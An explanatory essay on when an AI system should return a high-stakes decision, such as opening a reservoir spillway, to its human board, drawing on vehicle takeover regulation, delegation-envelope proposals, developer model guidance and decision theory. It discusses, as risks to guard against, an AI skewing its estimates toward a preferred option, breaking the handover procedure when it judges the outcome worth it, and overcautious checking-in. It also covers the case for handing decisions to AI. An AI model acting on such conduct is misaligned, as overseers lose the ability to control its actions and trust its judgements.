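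An earlier deadline is sometimes better than the latest possible one. Suppose a vote would do half a unit less damage on average than the default, while each hour of delay adds a tenth of a unit because the water is rising. If there is an even chance of reaching the board in the next hour, waiting that hour prevents an expected 0.25 units of damage and adds 0.1. Once the members are asleep and the chance is only 10%, waiting prevents an expected 0.05 units, which is less than the delay adds. The board should do this calculation in advance, since an AI doing it at ten o'clock could choose estimates that favor the option it already leans toward.

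### A car that asks first

Some cars already have to follow a rule of this kind. UN Regulation 157 (2020) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways while a human stays ready to take over. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties.

When the system can't continue, it issues a "transition demand", asking the driver to take over. The demand must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. It turns on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane, aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, until it stops or the driver takes over.

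The original limit was 60 km/h. A car at that speed travels about 167 metres in the ten seconds of waiting and then needs at least 4 seconds to stop. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). At the new limit, the car travels about 361 metres while it waits and needs at least 9 seconds to stop.

The regulation also makes the driver more likely to answer. The system has to check that the driver is seated and belted, and any screen the driver is using for something else must switch off when the demand begins. A reservoir board could similarly require its members to stay reachable by phone on stormy nights.

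The regulation requires the car to take a specific action by default, rather than the null action, because the car would leave its lane if the system simply stopped steering. Stopping on a motorway is still dangerous, and the amendments that raised the speed limit also added provisions on the manoeuvre. A spillway default needs the same kind of review when conditions change. It also needs an exception for emergencies, like the regulation's rule that the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure.

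### What counts as an answer

A driver who grabs the wheel has clearly taken over, but a board member who types "yes" may not have thought about the decision. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a short talk, proposes a stricter standard called a leash. Before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone, the AI would have to get approval from a person who understands the reasons for it, its benefits and its drawbacks. The AI might have to teach that person the background and even quiz them.

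The talk concedes that people would be under pressure to drop the leash because it slows everything down, and that regulators might use it to protect jobs. At the reservoir, a lesson and a quiz might also take an hour that the board doesn't have. Another problem is that the leash has a person approve the AI's own proposal, which acts as a recommendation. A low-impact AI could keep the quiz but limit it to facts the board listed beforehand, and let the members propose the option.

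Many people seem to want this division of labour. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking each about nine of 45 everyday tasks. Participants often wrote that they wanted the AI to do much of the work while people kept oversight or the final say. The tasks ranged from finding recipes to getting help with emotional distress, so the survey doesn't show what people want from a public body.

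### Delegation envelopes

The four-step procedure applies once the AI knows it must return a decision. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes identifying such decisions with a *delegation envelope*, the set of actions that an institution has authorised an agent to take without asking. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and outside it either escalates to someone with authority or abstains.

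An action is within bounds only if it is what the person asked for, rests on admissible evidence, follows a permitted method, and falls within the agent's authority. In one example, an agent rebooking a business trip may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin stays the same, and the fare rises by no more than 200. It needs approval for an international flight.

Often the agent can't be sure that an action passes. Armesto and Kolb therefore let it act only if

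P(the action passes all four tests) ≥ α(R)

Here R is the severity of the action (not the impact penalty), and the threshold α never falls as R rises. If the AI is 98% sure that the action passes each of the four tests, and the tests are independent, then it is 0.98⁴, or about 92%, sure that the action passes them all. That might be enough for a routine gate adjustment with a threshold of 90%, but not for the spillway, where the threshold is 99.9%.

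The formula concerns authority, so an AI may still have to ask before opening the spillway, even if it is certain that doing so will save the town. That suits a low-impact AI. But if the AI estimates both the probability and the severity, it can skew them towards the option it prefers. A written list of decisions that always go back to the board is cruder but harder to manipulate.

A list can still miss combinations. Armesto and Kolb point out that an institution may allow each step of a plan but forbid the whole. For example, someone may draft one payment and approve another, but not do both for the same payment. An AI allowed to make small gate adjustments could release as much water in forty of them as by opening the spillway, so the envelope also needs a limit on the night's total release.

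"Escalate or abstain" doesn't settle what happens if nobody answers, and at the reservoir abstaining leaves the spillway closed. The travel example does better because the agent can place a temporary hold on a fare while it seeks approval, then release it if the request fails. The reservoir AI could likewise use the wait to test the gate motors and draft warnings for the farmers, so that either choice is still possible at eleven. Armesto and Kolb offer their scheme as a framework for future experiments and report no experiments of their own.

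### Friction and rank

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) worry about agents that carry out requests too readily. They borrow management theory's term *zone of indifference* for the range of instructions that a subordinate follows without scrutiny. They write that in present AI systems, a request that doesn't trigger a safety filter falls inside this zone. When agents delegate work in a chain, each can pass a small misunderstanding on to the next.

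Their remedy is "dynamic cognitive friction". An agent should notice when a request is technically safe but so ambiguous in context that the agent should challenge it or have a human verify it. "You decide" is a good candidate for this treatment, because the board may have meant "advise us" or "carry out the usual plan".

They also call for stricter *liability firebreaks* for tasks that nobody can undo, which are points in a chain of delegation where somebody has to take on liability before the work continues. They would also have people specify what counts as success in highly subjective tasks. The choice between the fields and the town is highly subjective and can't be undone.

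Tomašev and colleagues want a steeper "authority gradient", or difference in rank, for irreversible tasks. But they also report that steep gradients in aviation and medicine contribute to errors because juniors don't speak up, and that an AI inclined to please may be reluctant to reject a request. A board that makes its AI strictly subordinate could therefore lose the objections it wanted. Explicitly instructing the AI to hand back the decision would help, since the AI would then be obeying the board when it objected.

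### What two developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It says Claude should comply if Anthropic itself asks it to stop or pause, because this "null action" is rarely harmful. Refusing is always compatible with the hard constraints, a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. But refusing may conflict with Claude's other priorities, and the document warns that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'".

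It lists checking in "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" among the faults of an overcautious model. It also says Claude should not take actions that "could cause severe or irreversible harm in the world", even if asked. Its guidance on scope includes a programming example in which Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, and should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

These instructions don't settle the spillway decision. Opening the spillway does irreversible harm, so the rule about such actions seems to favour leaving it closed, although the town could then lose far more. The warning about unhelpfulness favours opening it.

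The constitution's general view of rules is more useful here. Anthropic mostly prefers judgement, but thinks rules make most sense when mistakes would do serious harm, when an individual's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. A handover at the reservoir meets all three conditions. It meets the third because a board that knows the AI might give in has a reason to keep insisting.

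The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, discusses the risk that an assistant will pursue the wrong goal (OpenAI, 2025). It says the assistant should work out which of its actions are "sensitive to assumptions" about what the user wants, and ask the user questions "as appropriate". To limit errors in carrying out a task, it recommends "controlling side effects", expressing uncertainty and "staying within bounds". *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, adds that the company expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. At the reservoir, the missing detail is the decision itself, so an agent that filled it in would have a full bit of influence.

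Both documents state intentions, but scores on HumanAgencyBench and DelegationBench suggest that models vary widely in practice. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that from 12 November 2026 Anthropic's customers must also provide qualified human oversight of decisions affecting people's livelihoods or essential services, and disclose their use of AI to those people. Anyone who uses Claude to run dangerous autonomous equipment must be able to monitor it and shut it down, and the equipment must stay safe if it loses its connection to Claude. A dam operator would then need a fallback that works without the AI, and would have to decide whether closed gates are safe in a storm.

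### The case for deciding on the merits

All of this assumes the AI should avoid deciding if it can. The opposing view is that an AI that can see the right answer should act on it.

Deferring can do harm. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES; Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives the example of a partly automated car that meets a confusing situation and hands control to its driver, who has too little time to respond well. The ten-second wait in Regulation 157 reduces this danger, but a fixed wait can't guarantee that the driver will understand what is happening.

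The same objection applies to the reservoir. On the dangerous night from the coin-toss example, leaving the spillway closed does 10 units of damage on average and opening it does 1. Suppose the AI has an even chance of reaching the board, the board would certainly open the spillway, and the default is "closed". Following the procedure then leads to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 units of damage on average, compared with 1 if the AI simply opened the spillway. A default of "open if the risk exceeds 2%" would remove the difference if an instrument could measure the risk, so the objection is strongest when the board didn't foresee the case.

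*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, argues much more broadly that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI. This is partly because developers can aim directly at making an AI compassionate and scrupulous, whereas human evolution was not directed at either trait. The essay adds that AI could become far more intelligent than people and could act fast enough for a period of very rapid technological change.

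Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that revise their values through reflection, because present human values probably contain serious mistakes. Philosophers disagree, for instance, about whether adding people with barely happy lives makes the world better, and a future arranged around the wrong answer might lose nearly all its possible value. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world without a handoff to such AIs would have less than a tenth of the value of one run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories, and that the compromise world would have less than a tenth of the value of one run on the correct theory, if there is one. A reader who doubts these guesses about the far future can still accept the simpler claim that a better judge should decide.

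The essay answers the worry that humans would lose their say by arguing that representative democracy is already a kind of handoff, and that on some plausible views the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them. But voters can remove their representatives, a safeguard the comparison leaves out. A board that hands over one spillway decision can take back the next, but a society that had handed over its legal system, as the essay envisages, might not be able to take it back.

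Bentham's Bulldog also sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions. People should have strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming. The AI should be good at philosophy, willing to change its values for good reasons, and otherwise stable in its preferences. It should also be intelligent enough for the decisions and have proved itself on smaller ones, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog says that current systems lack stable preferences, and wants a period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI. This argument gives little support to handing the spillway decision to a current model, and more to asking it for advice.

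A reflective AI would also be harder to test. If its values can change, how it handled earlier storms is weaker evidence of how it will handle the next one, and the board may not know about a change until the gates move.

### Delegating one decision or all of them

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* works out how good an AI has to be before a person should let it decide. It considers how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its *reach*, meaning the options and problems it has access to. It treats the person and the AI as ideal reasoners who maximise expected value, though neither is one in practice.

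A person should let an AI that shares her values make any decision at all if and only if she *totally trusts* it. She totally trusts the AI if, whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least t, she also expects that quantity to be at least t. This condition must hold for every quantity and every t, and it rarely does.

If her values may differ from the AI's, the condition is stricter. If she learned exactly what the AI believes and wants, she would have to agree with its ranking of two actions whenever she preferred one to the other. The proof assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible actions is rich enough.

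Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. Suppose an inspection every evening shows whether the dam is sound, with no risk of failure, or cracked, with a 10% risk of failure. The dam is cracked one night in five. The AI can interpret the inspection but the board can't, and the AI cares three times as much about damage to farmland as the board does.

Without the inspection, leaving the spillway closed does 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of damage on average and opening it does 1, so the board does better to open it every night. The AI opens it only when the dam is cracked, which does 0.2 units of damage on average by the board's reckoning. Delegating to the AI therefore reduces the damage by 0.8 units a night, even though the AI has the wrong values. The reduction would be the same if the AI cared nine times as much about farmland as the board does. If it cared more than ten times as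 much, it would never open the spillway, and the average damage would rise to 2.

Suppose the board delegates every spillway decision, whatever the risk. The board wants the spillway open when the risk exceeds 1%, but the AI wants it open only when the risk exceeds 3%. On a night with a 2% risk, the AI leaves it closed, which causes 2 units of damage on average, while opening it would cause 1. An AI that cared only 10% more about farmland than the board does would open the spillway above 1.1%, so it would still make the wrong choice at a risk of 1.05%. The AI would need exactly the same values as the board to avoid every such mistake.

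Better knowledge doesn't always make up for different values even in a single kind of decision. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She would open it and average 2. Bob knows one value that the box doesn't contain, but a random bonus of 4 or penalty of 3 distorts how much he wants to open it. If he decides, Alice averages about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. (The paper's score for Bob is worse than it should be, because its sum leaves out two cases in which he opens a winning box, but its verdict is right.)

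Reach can change the result even when values and knowledge are the same. In another example, Alice can open three boxes, and Bob can open the same three plus two that always pay. Alice averages 0.67 and Bob averages 1.9, so she gains by delegating as long as his fee is below 1.23. A reservoir AI might arrange for a dam upstream to hold back water, an option the board hadn't considered. But the paper's examples of options that humans lack include sophisticated manipulation, and a low-impact AI is supposed to leave most of its reach unused.

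The paper suggests that people could learn whom to trust by delegating repeatedly and comparing results, and its preliminary simulations converge on the better choice. It warns that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise. A board that faces a serious storm only a few times a year would learn slowly, and a failed trial could destroy the town.

The two approaches therefore depend on different assumptions:

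| | If the AI decides on the merits | If the AI asks, waits and takes a default |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Close enough to the board's for every case it will meet, and identical if it may meet any case | It keeps to the procedure even when it is sure the result will be worse |
| Knowledge | Enough of an advantage over the board to outweigh any difference in values | It recognises a handover, and the board or its default is good enough |
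| Reach | Its extra options do more good than harm | It can't alter the deadline, the messages, the default or the gate controls beyond its instructions |

The values in the right-hand column are not trivial. An AI that cares a great deal about the town has a motive to break the procedure on a night when the default would destroy the town. The board can put the deadline and default into separate gate controls, so that the outcome depends less on the AI's willingness to comply. It can't do the same for an AI that decides on the merits, because it is relying on that AI's judgement.
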